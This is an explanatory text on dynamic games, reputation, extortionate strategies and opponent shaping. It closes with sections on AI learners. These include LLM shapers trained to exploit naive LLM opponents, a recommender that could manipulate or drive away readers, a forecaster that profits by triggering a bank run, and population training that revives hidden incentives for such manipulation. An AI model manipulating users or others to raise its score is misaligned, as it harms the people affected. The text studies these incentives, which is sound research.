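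They also consider the more technical objection that the definition treats relevance as all or nothing. A tiny change to the payoffs could make every detail of the past slightly relevant, and the restriction would then exclude nothing. They respond by keeping only the equilibria of the altered game that lie close to a Markov perfect equilibrium of the original. They prove that, apart from exceptional cases, such equilibria exist.

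### The fish war

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, studied two countries that share a stock of fish, x. If the countries catch c₁ and c₂, their payoffs for the year are log c₁ and log c₂, so doubling a catch always adds the same amount. The fish left in the sea then grow into next year's stock:

next stock = (x − c₁ − c₂)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. If nobody fishes, the stock settles at 1.

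To find an equilibrium, suppose that each country always catches a fixed share of the stock. If the stock is 1% larger this year, a country's catch is about 1% larger this year, α% larger next year, α² % larger the year after, and so on. Because payoffs are logarithms, the value of the extra stock is proportional to

1 + αδ + (αδ)² + … = 1/(1 − αδ)

The value of starting a year with stock x is therefore log x/(1 − αδ) plus a constant. Applying this to next year's stock, country 1 chooses its catch to maximise

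log c₁ + [αδ/(1 − αδ)] × log(x − c₁ − c₂)

A slightly larger catch raises the first term at the rate 1/c₁ and lowers the second at the rate [αδ/(1 − αδ)]/(x − c₁ − c₂). At the best catch these rates are equal, which gives

c₁ = [(1 − αδ)/αδ] × (x − c₁ − c₂)

Country 2 faces the same problem, so c₂ = c₁. Solving for the catch gives

c₁ = c₂ = x(1 − αδ)/(2 − αδ)

This is a fixed share of the stock, as we assumed. When αδ = 0.5, each country catches a third of the stock and the remaining third stays in the sea.

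A joint manager who cared equally about both countries would count the loss from a smaller stock twice, because both countries will have fewer fish. Doubling that loss gives a combined catch of 1 − αδ of the stock, which leaves αδ in the sea:

| αδ | Left by two rivals | Left by a joint manager |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 75% |

Myopic countries (δ = 0) leave no fish because they give no weight to next year's stock. Far-sighted countries leave some fish for their own future catch, but too few, because each ignores how its fishing reduces the other's future catch.

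Both countries eventually catch less because of this. Suppose α is 5/9 and δ is 0.9, so that αδ = 0.5. The stock settles at 0.25 under rivalry, and each country catches 0.084 a year. Under joint management, it settles at 0.42 and each catches 0.105, about a quarter more, even though each takes a smaller share of the stock.

The problem gets worse with more countries. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) solves the model for N countries, and its formula implies that they leave αδ/(αδ + N(1 − αδ)) of the stock. At αδ = 0.5, four countries leave a fifth and nine leave a tenth.

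More patient rivals leave more fish, but still fewer than a joint manager would. With α = 5/9, two rivals leave 38% of the stock as δ approaches 1, while a joint manager leaves 56%. *A note on an equilibrium in the great fish war game* (Nowak, 2006) studies countries that maximise their long-run average payoff instead of a discounted total. These countries end up with a larger stock and a larger catch than in the discounted games.

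In Levhari and Mirman's equilibrium, each country responds to the current stock and ignores how the other behaved in the past. If the countries can also make threats, they can do better. At αδ = 0.5, suppose each agrees to catch a quarter of the stock, the share a joint manager would choose, and both return to catching a third forever if either takes more. A country that breaks the agreement does best by catching 37.5% of the stock. Its gain, after subtracting the loss from leaving fewer fish, is log 1.125, or about 0.12. It then loses the same amount in every later year because both countries have gone back to catching a third, so the threat works when δ is at least 1/2. Since α is below 1, αδ can equal 0.5 only if δ is above 1/2, so the threat always works in this case.

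*The Great Fish War* (1982), a Caltech working paper whose title resembles Levhari and Mirman's, also examines whether credible retaliation can enforce cooperation. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) finds that threats can make all the countries better off, but that repeated or severe violations limit how much cooperation is possible.

Even without threats, a game over a shared resource can have many equilibria. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that a standard model has infinitely many if the resource is productive enough. In all of them, players eventually overexploit the resource, but in some they first keep the stock close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. So knowing that players respond only to the state may not be enough to predict how quickly they will deplete the resource.

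### Building a plant to keep a rival out

When a country leaves more fish in the sea, its rival benefits too. Changing the state can also harm a rival, as when a firm invests to keep a competitor out of its market.

Suppose one firm has a market to itself and earns 10 per round. Next round, another firm will decide whether to enter permanently. If the existing firm has a normal plant, its best response to entry is to share the market, and each firm then earns 4 per round. It could instead flood the market and make the entrant lose money, but it would then earn less than 4, so a threat to do so isn't credible.

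The existing firm can also build a larger plant now for 20. Extra output would then be so cheap that flooding the market would become the firm's best response to entry. After entry, the existing firm would earn 3 per round and the other firm would lose 1, so the other firm stays out.

With δ = 0.9, the existing firm will earn 10 per round from next round on if it builds the large plant, and 4 per round with the normal one. Valued at next round, these profits are worth 100 and 40. Building the large plant therefore raises the present value of the firm's future profits by 0.9 × (100 − 40) = 54, which is more than the plant costs. It is worth building when δ is at least 0.77. The other firm, if it has the same discount factor, loses profits worth 36 today.

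The large plant pays for itself only if it changes the competitor's decision. If no competitor could enter, the existing firm would earn 10 per round with either plant. If the competitor were certain to enter, the existing firm would earn 3 with the large plant and 4 with the normal one. In both cases the 20 would be wasted. The existing firm therefore has to predict what its competitor would do in each state to decide whether to build the large plant.

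### Players who look ahead by different amounts

If two countries in the fish war have different discount factors, the patient one leaves fish that the impatient one then catches. Each country's best catch follows the earlier formula with its own δ. With α = 5/9, a country with δ = 0.9 catches as much as the two countries together leave in the sea, while a country with δ = 0.6 catches twice that amount. The patient country gets a quarter of the stock, the impatient one gets half, and a quarter is left. If both had δ = 0.9, they would leave a third.

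*Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which one player is more patient than the other and every payment to one comes from the other. If both players had the same discount factor, the game would be zero-sum and Shapley's theorem would apply. With different factors, both players can gain from the same series of payments because they value it differently.

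In one example, the patient player has a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and the impatient player has δ = 0.1. The impatient player can stay in the starting state, where nobody pays anything, or move to a second state where the patient player chooses what happens. There, the patient player can pay 1 and return to the start, or collect 1 in that round and every later one. If the impatient player expects the patient player to collect, staying in the starting state is better, and both get 0.

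But the impatient player gives later rounds so little weight that it values the loss of those endless payments at only 1/9, while the patient player values receiving them at 9. If the patient player offers 1/9 upfront, the impatient player has no reason to refuse, and the patient player keeps about 8.89. Without an upfront payment, the patient player can promise to choose at random in the second state, paying with probability 10/19 and collecting otherwise. The impatient player then breaks even by moving, while the patient player expects about 6.6.

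The promise has to be binding because, once the second state arrives, the patient player would rather collect than keep the promise. Bahmani and colleagues show that the result can therefore depend on who announces a strategy first, unlike in Shapley's games. The best strategy may also require randomising and remembering how play reached the current state.

To predict a player in such games, others need an estimate of how far ahead that player looks. In the fish war, observers could work this out from the catches. If α is 5/9 and two identical rivals leave a third of the stock, their δ must be 0.9, whereas leaving a fifth would imply a δ of 0.6. Observers must also know that the two are rivals, because a joint manager with δ = 0.6 would also leave a third.

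Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, apply the same idea to movement. For example, a far-sighted driver starts slowing down further ahead of a busy intersection than a myopic driver does. Their method starts with a guess at each person's or robot's discount factor, calculates the equilibrium paths, and adjusts the guess until the paths fit the observed movements. They tested it on simulated delivery robots and on real data from people walking, cycling and driving. On average, it reduced the error in the paths by more than 33% relative to leading methods that typically assume people care equally about every moment.

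In this model, everyone plans all their movements at the start and doesn't revise them in response to the others. The estimated discount factors therefore measure how much people care about later moments, but they can't show whether a driver slows down partly to change what another driver will do.

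## When does a player gain by changing how others will behave?

A driver who slows down early for a junction is looking ahead, but isn't necessarily trying to change what another driver does.

### Looking ahead without trying to influence anyone

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) studies players who learn about their environment as they play, sometimes with a mistaken idea of how it works. In an appendix, the players maximise a discounted total but believe that the environment is stationary, so they think nothing they do will alter how others behave later. This belief leaves them no reason to influence anyone, however high δ is.

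These players may still give up some payoff now to learn something. Suppose a familiar action yields 2 in every round, and an untried one yields either 3 in every round or 0 in every round, with equal probability. Trying the new action once yields 1.5 on average, which is 0.5 less than the familiar action. The player will then keep using the new action if it yields 3 and return to the familiar one if it yields 0, so later rounds will average 2.5 instead of 2. The experiment is worthwhile when 0.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 1/2. Here the current action affects the continuation value only by changing what the player will know.

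Esponda and Pouzo prove that once behaviour has settled and experimenting can teach nothing more, these far-sighted players choose as myopic players with the same beliefs would. This can greatly reduce their payoffs. Suppose Row has δ = 0.9 and plays the usual prisoner's dilemma against Column, who plays grim trigger, but Row thinks that Column cooperates with some fixed, unknown probability. Defecting is better whatever that probability is, so Row defects at once and earns a total of 14 instead of the 30 it would earn by always cooperating. Column defects in every round from the second on, and Row concludes that Column was never very cooperative. Row's forecasts become accurate, but Row never discovers that its own first move caused the defections.

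### A reputation for fighting

Suppose a chain store has a branch in each of 100 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, having seen what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war:

| | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain shares | 0.5 | 0 |
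| Rival enters, chain fights | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten off, so by backward induction every rival enters and the chain always shares the market. Reinhard Selten called this the *chain-store paradox*, because it seems sensible for the chain to fight early on to deter later rivals. According to the theory, even after 50 price wars, the 51st rival should expect the chain to share.

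*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolves the paradox by making the rivals slightly unsure of the chain's payoffs. Suppose the rivals think there is a 10% chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. An ordinary chain can then gain by behaving like a strong one, much as ordinary players can gain by following grim trigger in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

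With these payoffs, a rival enters only if the chance of a price war is at most 1/2. If it enters and the chain fights, Bayes' rule then at least doubles the probability that the chain is strong, because a strong chain always fights. The probability can go from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%, but by then no rival would enter. An ordinary chain therefore has to fight at most three times to deter everyone else, which is well worth doing when many towns remain. The early rivals can work this out, so they stay out. The equilibrium changes only near the end:

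| Towns left | Rival's belief that the chain is strong | Chance that an ordinary chain would fight | Overall chance of a fight | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | 100% | Stay out |
| 4 | 10% | 78% | 80% | Stay out |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 40% | Enter |
| 2, after one fight | 25% | 33% | 50% | Either |
| 1, after two fights | 50% | 0% | 50% | Either |

In the last two rows, the rival stays out half the time. An ordinary chain that has just fought therefore expects to gain 1, which equals what it lost by fighting, so it is willing to randomise. Over the whole game, an ordinary chain expects to earn 194, or 2 in each of the first 97 towns, instead of nothing. Even if the rivals had thought there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain was strong, they would have stayed out until nine towns were left.

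Nobody tests the chain in the first 97 towns, so its reputation stays at 10%. Rivals stay out because the chain would fight to protect its reputation if they entered. The chain must also care enough about later towns to fight. Fighting lowers its payoff by 1 now and can raise it by at most 2 in each later town, so it can't be worthwhile unless 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3. Kreps and Wilson find that below this threshold, an ordinary chain gives in to the first rival that enters.

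*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches a similar result by assuming that rivals have a different doubt about the firm. The firm always loses by fighting in any one market, but its rivals suspect that it might follow a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. Without some such doubt, rivals could learn nothing about the firm's future behaviour from its past. As the doubt approaches zero, the firm's threat can still deter rivals, but the probability of a price war also approaches zero.

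Reputation is hard to identify from market data because a reputation that deters rivals may leave no fights to observe. Milgrom and Roberts mention early twentieth-century government studies that found shipping companies using "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter other entrants. They also suggest that price wars with Maxwell House may have helped keep Procter & Gamble's Folger's coffee out of New York City.

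### What a patient player can secure

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, ask how much a reputation is worth in general. In their model, one long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once. They use the *Stackelberg payoff* as a benchmark, which is the most the long-lived player could get by publicly committing to one action before the opponent chooses.

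For example, a shop chooses the quality of its goods while a new customer decides whether to buy, and later customers can see the quality it chose:

| | Customer buys | Customer doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Low quality | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Low quality always gives the shop 1 more, so in a single round the customer expects low quality and doesn't buy. If the shop could commit to high quality, customers would buy and the shop would get 2.

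Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance that the shop is committed to high quality. A customer refuses to buy only if they think the chance of high quality is 1/2 or less. Each time a customer refuses and the shop supplies high quality anyway, customers' estimate of the chance that it is committed at least doubles. An estimate of 1% can double only six times without passing 100%, so a shop that always supplies high quality will face at most six refusals.

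The worst case is that all six come first. The shop then gets −1 six times and 2 ever after, a normalised average of

−(1 − δ⁶) + 2δ⁶ = 3δ⁶ − 1

This is 0.59 at δ = 0.9 and 1.82 at δ = 0.99. The shop could follow this plan in any Nash equilibrium, so no equilibrium can give it less. If the customers' initial probability were one in a million, they could refuse 19 times, and the shop would still be guaranteed 1.48 at δ = 0.99. With the original probability, the guaranteed payoff is negative when δ is below about 0.83, which is worse than the 0 the shop can get by always choosing low quality.

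*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) proves the general theorem in the same way. The bound still approaches the Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1, even if the customers also suspect other kinds of commitment. In the folk theorems, patience makes a wide range of payoffs possible, whereas here it raises the lowest payoff the long-lived player can get. This effect depends on the player expecting to play for a very long time, as *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) emphasises.

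Two conditions limit what a reputation can do. First, opponents must be able to see the behaviour. If customers learn about a shop's quality only when someone buys, a shop without customers can't demonstrate it. Levine and Fudenberg have to modify their theorem for such cases. Second, the opponent's best reply must depend on what they expect. A new partner who plays Row for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma will defect even if certain that Row will cooperate, so a reputation for unconditional cooperation wouldn't help Row.

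The shop may do better by cheating occasionally, so the theorem also doesn't imply that it will always supply high quality. If customers see quality only imperfectly, one bad report hardly affects a good reputation, so the shop is tempted to cheat. Wolitzky describes a 2004 result by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson in which the reputation eventually disappears. In *Reputations in Repeated Games* (2015), Mailath and Samuelson therefore distinguish the payoff a player can expect at the start from the payoff in the distant future, to which the bound no longer applies.

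A reputation can last if customers stay unsure what kind of shop they are dealing with. They may stay unsure because there is a small, constant chance that the shop has changed hands, or because they remember only recent rounds. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, this limited memory produces cycles in which the shop builds up a clean record, exploits it, and starts again.

### When the opponent is patient too

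A customer who buys once only has to predict today's quality, but a patient opponent must also consider what would happen after changing their own behaviour. Suppose Row has taken the same action a thousand times while Column kept making a poor reply. Column can be confident that Row will continue as long as Column does, but Row might be planning to punish Column for switching to a better reply. Their past play contains no evidence about how Row would respond to a switch, so it may never persuade Column to try one.

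Wolitzky reports that this can undermine the theorem even when Row is much more patient than Column. The problem does not arise if Row's action already holds Column to the minimax payoff, because Column then has nothing worse to fear. Random noise in what the players observe can also help, because it produces histories that would otherwise never occur and lets Column see how Row responds to them.

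Equally patient players can fail to reach an outcome they both want. In an example by Cripps and Jonathan Thomas, both players get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to B. If the players are patient enough and the chance of commitment is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both average almost 0, even though it seems that either could bring about the good outcome by choosing B repeatedly. Patience makes Row willing to spend longer convincing Column, but it also lets Column wait for stronger evidence before responding.

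If the players want different outcomes, they may try to outlast each other. Kreps and Wilson consider a chain that faces the same rival in every round. The rival might also be strong, in which case it gains from entering even if the chain fights. An ordinary rival can then pretend to be strong too, and each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first.

With the payoffs above and 50 rounds left, an ordinary chain loses 1 by fighting another round and gains 2 in each remaining round if the rival gives up. It is therefore willing to continue if the rival has about a 1% chance of giving up in each round. The rival loses 0.5 by fighting and gains 0.5 per remaining round if the chain gives up, so it needs about a 2% chance. Since both can be willing to fight on at such low odds, a long and damaging conflict is possible even if both sides are ordinary.

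### A fixed strategy that rewards cooperation unequally

A reputation works through an opponent's beliefs about what kind of player they face. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can also influence an opponent with a simple, fixed response to the previous round. *Autocratic Strategies of Multi-State Games* (Palasciano, 2020) explains that Press and Dyson's *zero-determinant strategies* force a linear relation between the two players' expected payoffs, whatever the other player does.

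For example, suppose Row wants to gain twice as much as Column from their relationship. Call a player's payoff minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection, the player's surplus. The strategy below does this in the usual prisoner's dilemma:

| What happened last round | Chance that Row cooperates now | Row's surplus minus twice Column's |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Only Row cooperated | 0.1 | −1 − 8 = −9 |
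| Only Column cooperated | 0.6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Over a long game, Row must switch from cooperation to defection as often as from defection to cooperation, give or take one. Row stops cooperating with probability 0.2 after mutual cooperation and 0.9 after being exploited. Row starts again with probability 0.6 after exploiting Column and never after mutual defection. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the long-run shares of rounds with the first three outcomes, then

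0.2f₁ + 0.9f₂ = 0.6f₃

Multiplying by 10 and rearranging gives −2f₁ − 9f₂ + 6f₃ = 0. The left-hand side is the average of the last column in the table, so Row's average surplus is exactly twice Column's, however Column plays.

If Column always defects, each player averages 1. If Column tosses a coin in every round, Row averages 2.47 and Column 1.74. If Column always cooperates, Row averages 3.5 and Column 2.25. Column can raise its own payoff only by raising Row's twice as much. It does best by always cooperating, even though it then gets less than the 3 it would get from steady mutual cooperation. Strategies like Row's are called extortionate.

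Row can also use the method to fix Column's payoff. If Row cooperates with probabilities 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 after the four outcomes, Column averages 2 whatever it does. Column then has no reason to prefer one action to another, so Row controls Column's payoff completely without influencing its behaviour.

Discounting makes the first round matter, so the number of switches no longer balances as it does without discounting. To get twice Column's discounted surplus, Row must defect in the first round and divide each probability in the table by δ. At δ = 0.9 the probabilities become 0.89, 0.11, 0.67 and 0, and a Column who always cooperates still averages 2.25 to Row's 3.5. At δ = 0.7 one of them would have to exceed 1. The reason, given by Palasciano's recursion, is that Row must use later payoffs to offset the effect of Column's current action. If later payoffs have too little weight,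 the offset needed may be larger than any the game allows.

The strategy benefits its user only if Column adapts to it. Palasciano reports that Press and Dyson showed that an extortionate player can gain a growing share of the payoffs against an opponent who improves step by step. But a strategy that does well against one adaptable opponent may do badly in a population where successful strategies spread. If two extortionate players meet, each must have twice the other's surplus, so both surpluses are zero and each player gets 1. Both surpluses are also zero when an extortionate player meets a tit-for-tat player, who never falls more than one betrayal behind, because the two players' average payoffs must then be equal. In a population of tit-for-tat players who get 3 with one another, an extortionate newcomer therefore gets only 1.

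Unconditional cooperators are easier to exploit. An extortionate newcomer earns 3.5 against them, while they earn 3 with one another, so extortion spreads at first. As it becomes more common, extortionists meet one another more often, and they lose their advantage once they make up 2/7 (about 29%) of the population.

### Exploiting a known learning rule

A player who knows how an opponent learns can choose actions for the lessons the opponent will draw from them. In the following game, Row chooses A or B, and Column makes a large bet on A, a small bet on A, or no bet:

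| | Column bets large | Column bets small | Column doesn't bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | −1, 5 | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, −3 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

B is at least as good as A for Row in every column, so a myopic Row has no reason to play A. If Column uses fictitious play, it makes the large bet when Row has played A in more than half of past rounds, the small bet when that share is between 1/4 and 1/2, and no bet when it is lower. If Row always plays B, Column soon stops betting and both get 0.

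Now suppose they will play 400 rounds, without discounting, and Column starts with the large bet. Row can play A for 100 rounds and B for the remaining 300:

| Rounds | Row plays | Column's bet | Row's total | Column's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | A | Large | −100 | 500 |
| 101–200 | B | Large | 0 | −300 |
| 201–400 | B | Small | 200 | −200 |

Row gains 100 overall by playing A for the first 100 rounds to teach Column to expect it. Row couldn't gain by announcing a fixed probability of playing A, because no such probability gives Row more than 0 per round. Teaching works because Column's average changes slowly and still includes the first 100 rounds long after Row has stopped playing A.

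Column's total is 0, and no single bet repeated for all 400 rounds would have given it more. Column therefore has no *regret* in the technical sense, which compares a player's total with what the best fixed action would have earned. But Column would have saved 200 by not betting in the rounds when it made the small bet. A learner has no *swap regret* if it also could not have gained by replacing one action with another in this way.

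Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan showed in 2019 that, under mild assumptions, a player facing a no-regret learner can get roughly as much as by committing to the best fixed probabilities. The player can sometimes get more, as Row does here, if the learner has more than two actions and relies on average past payoffs, but not if the learner has no swap regret. How much a player can exploit a learner therefore depends on which no-regret rule the learner uses.

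### Learning how to shape a learner

We worked out Row's plan in the betting game by hand. *Opponent shaping* is a family of methods that let a program learn such plans. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an early one, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), in 2018.

Many programs learn by making small changes to the numbers that define their strategy, in whichever direction increases their expected payoff. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two players' expected payoffs, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be one such number for each. An ordinary learner treats θ₂ as fixed and changes θ₁ in proportion to ∂V₁/∂θ₁, the rate at which its own payoff rises with θ₁. LOLA adds a second term:

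∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here η is the size of the opponent's learning steps. The last factor measures how much changing θ₁ alters the opponent's next step, and the one before it measures how much that step benefits player 1. As with the gain from a better state, the extra term is zero if player 1 can't affect the step or doesn't benefit from it.

For example, suppose Column cooperates half the time in a long prisoner's dilemma, and Row cooperates with probability 1/2 whether Column cooperated or defected in the last round. With average payoffs and η = 0.1, the rule gives:

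| Row's chance of cooperating | Direct effect on Row's payoff | Effect through Column's next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Column cooperates | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| After Column defects | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

An ordinary learner would lower both probabilities and drift towards constant defection. LOLA raises the first and lowers the second, which moves Row towards tit for tat. It does this because rewarding cooperation makes Column learn to cooperate more. If Column's learning steps were half as large, the first total would also be negative, so Row gains from influencing Column this way only if Column learns quickly enough.

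*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes three limitations of LOLA. It assumes that the player knows the opponent's learning rule, it relies on second derivatives that are hard to estimate accurately, and it considers only the opponent's next step. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues addressed these problems with *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, or M-FOS, which treats a series of games as one larger game. The opponent learns between games, and the shaper is rewarded for its total payoff over the series. The shaper can therefore learn by trial and error how to influence the opponent's behaviour to its own advantage.

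*Advantage Alignment*, a 2025 method by Juan Agustin Duque and colleagues, avoids simulating the opponent's learning steps. An action's *advantage* is the amount by which its expected total exceeds the player's average in that situation. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the formula. For two players, player 1 learns from a modified advantage,

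A₁(now) + βδ × [δA₁(last round) + δ²A₁(two rounds ago) + …] × A₂(now)

where β sets the strength of the shaping. If recent rounds went better than expected for player 1, the bracket is positive and the formula favours actions that benefit player 2. If they went worse, it favours actions that harm player 2.

Suppose β is 1, δ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and +2 for player 2, with the signs reversed for defecting. If player 1's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, its modified advantage is now 2.24 for cooperating and −2.24 for defecting. If the earlier advantage was −2, the modified advantage is −4.24 for cooperating and 4.24 for defecting. Player 1 therefore learns to reciprocate without being instructed to copy the other player's moves.

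### Exploitation and cooperation by language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the M-FOS approach to language models as ShapeLLM. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, played series of five games with 20 rounds each. One copy, the naive learner, saw the previous round's actions and updated its strategy after every game. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of all outcomes in the series, and it updated only at the end of the series, to maximise its total payoff over all 100 rounds.

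The researchers compared each pair with a baseline of two naive learners. The prisoner's dilemma gave a lone defector 4 instead of the usual 5. In the chicken game, a player who drives straight while the other swerves gets 3 and the other gets 1, but both lose 5 if neither swerves. These are the average payoffs per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
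| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the first three games the shaper took nearly everything available. An extortionate strategy that left the opponent with at least 1 could have earned at most 3.67 in this prisoner's dilemma. The shaper earned more because its opponent learned to keep cooperating for a payoff of 0.10, although it could have had 1 by always defecting. During training the shaper first cooperated often, then cut back sharply, held steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally cut back further. The scores come from games played after training, so they don't show how long an opponent that kept learning would continue to cooperate.

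When a naive learner had a count of outcomes within each game, both players still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extra information in the running count doesn't explain the result. Shapers also succeeded against opponents that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, though they had to encourage the least cooperative ones for longer before they could exploit them.

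Both players did better in the last two games. In the stag hunt, both get 4 if they hunt a stag together. A player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing, while hunting a hare is safe. Naive learners settled on hares in 90% of runs, but with a shaper, every run settled on stags. The shaper was still maximising its own payoff, which was highest when the opponent also did well.

In the final game, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and the shaper taught its opponent to cooperate. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating would then be the shaper's best move even against a defector, so in equilibrium the shaper would cooperate while the opponent exploited it.

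### When both players shape

ShapeLLM's main experiments pair one shaper with one naive learner, so the exploitation seen there may not carry over to two shapers. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that two LOLA players learn tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas two ordinary learners reliably end up defecting. But M-FOS outperforms LOLA-based players in the same game, so a method that cooperates with its own copy can still lose to one that looks further ahead.

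Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in InvestESG, a simulation in which five companies and three investors make decisions over 100 years of climate risk. Each company pays for its own climate mitigation, while everyone benefits from the lower risk. The simulation's original settings produced little conflict between private and collective interests, so the researchers created one by making mitigation 70 times as effective.

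Under these conditions, players trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than players trained with a standard method, whether or not the standard method also rewarded investors for backing greener companies. They also spent much less on mitigation to reach the same final climate risk.

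## Does ignoring later rewards remove the incentive to shape them?

In theory, a player with δ = 0 has no reason to give up anything now to change the state or another player's later behaviour. Some AI researchers have therefore proposed short-sighted objectives for programs that might otherwise learn to manipulate their users or tamper with their own scores. But a training process adjusts a learning program step by step, rather than having it work out its best reply from the objective, so the program may end up less short-sighted than its objective.

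### Three meanings of "myopic"

Suppose a program recommends one article a day and scores a point if the reader clicks on it. If a new reader arrives at random each day, today's article can't affect tomorrow's score, so the program's best choice doesn't depend on δ.

If the same reader comes back every day, today's article may change what that reader clicks on tomorrow. The designer can still give the program an objective that counts only today's click, as in the myopic grid of weights from earlier. Training produces a policy, the rule the program uses to pick articles, and that policy may or may not give up a click today to gain several next week.

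These three things are easy to confuse, because a program that has only served new readers will look myopic whatever its objective. Giving up a click never led to more clicks later, so the program's record contains no evidence about what it would do with readers who return. A program with a myopic objective may also have a model of its environment that lets it predict later events, even though Richens and colleagues showed that one-step goals don't require one.

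### Forecasts that make themselves true

Giving later rounds no weight also doesn't remove the incentive for influence that raises the current round's score. Suppose a program publishes the probability that a bank will fail this week, and is scored only on that forecast's accuracy. If it publishes a low number, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 10%. If it publishes a high number, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99%.

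The program can publish an honest forecast in either case, 10% or 99%. The expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first forecast and 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for the second. The program scores better by causing the panic because this makes the outcome easier to predict. It doesn't give up anything today for a reward next week, so setting δ to 0 makes no difference.

A myopic objective does rule out a different kind of manipulation, at least for a program that maximises it perfectly. Such a program won't make a bad forecast now in order to make later events easier to predict.

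### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports an early test of whether learning programs with myopic objectives behave myopically. It calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve a program's score. The incentive is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

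For example, a recommender could become more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, so the incentive to do this is present. It stays hidden if the program gets no data on how its choices affect who comes back. Even if the incentive is revealed, the program may not pursue it, because driving readers away might be too difficult to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

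In one test, a program guesses two random numbers each round, each averaging 0, with the goal of minimising its squared error. For the current round alone, the best guess for both is 0. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Such a guess raises the expected error by at least 0.25 in the current round and lowers it in the next.

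In the other, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent's move is its own move from the previous round. These are its rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile when the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. With δ = 0 the program should defect, which is what the researchers wanted. The basic learners in both tests almost always behaved as the myopic objective implies.

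### How selection brings the future back

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Every learner still had δ = 0, but in large populations they often learned to cooperate.

A learner that has cooperated for several rounds gets a reward of 0 in the current round, while one that has defected gets −1/2. The selection step is therefore more likely to copy the cooperator, even though the cooperator could have got 1/2 this round by defecting. This happens because selection compares learners whose own past moves have put them in different situations, whereas a learner's own updates compare two actions from the same situation.

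Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals, so selection happens more often. It also appeared when the researchers replaced selection with an outer learning process that maximised total reward over several rounds. Over ten rounds, a learner that always cooperates gives up 5 and gets back 9, so a process that adds up those rewards will favour it. When the outer process counted the reward from only one round, the learners didn't cooperate.

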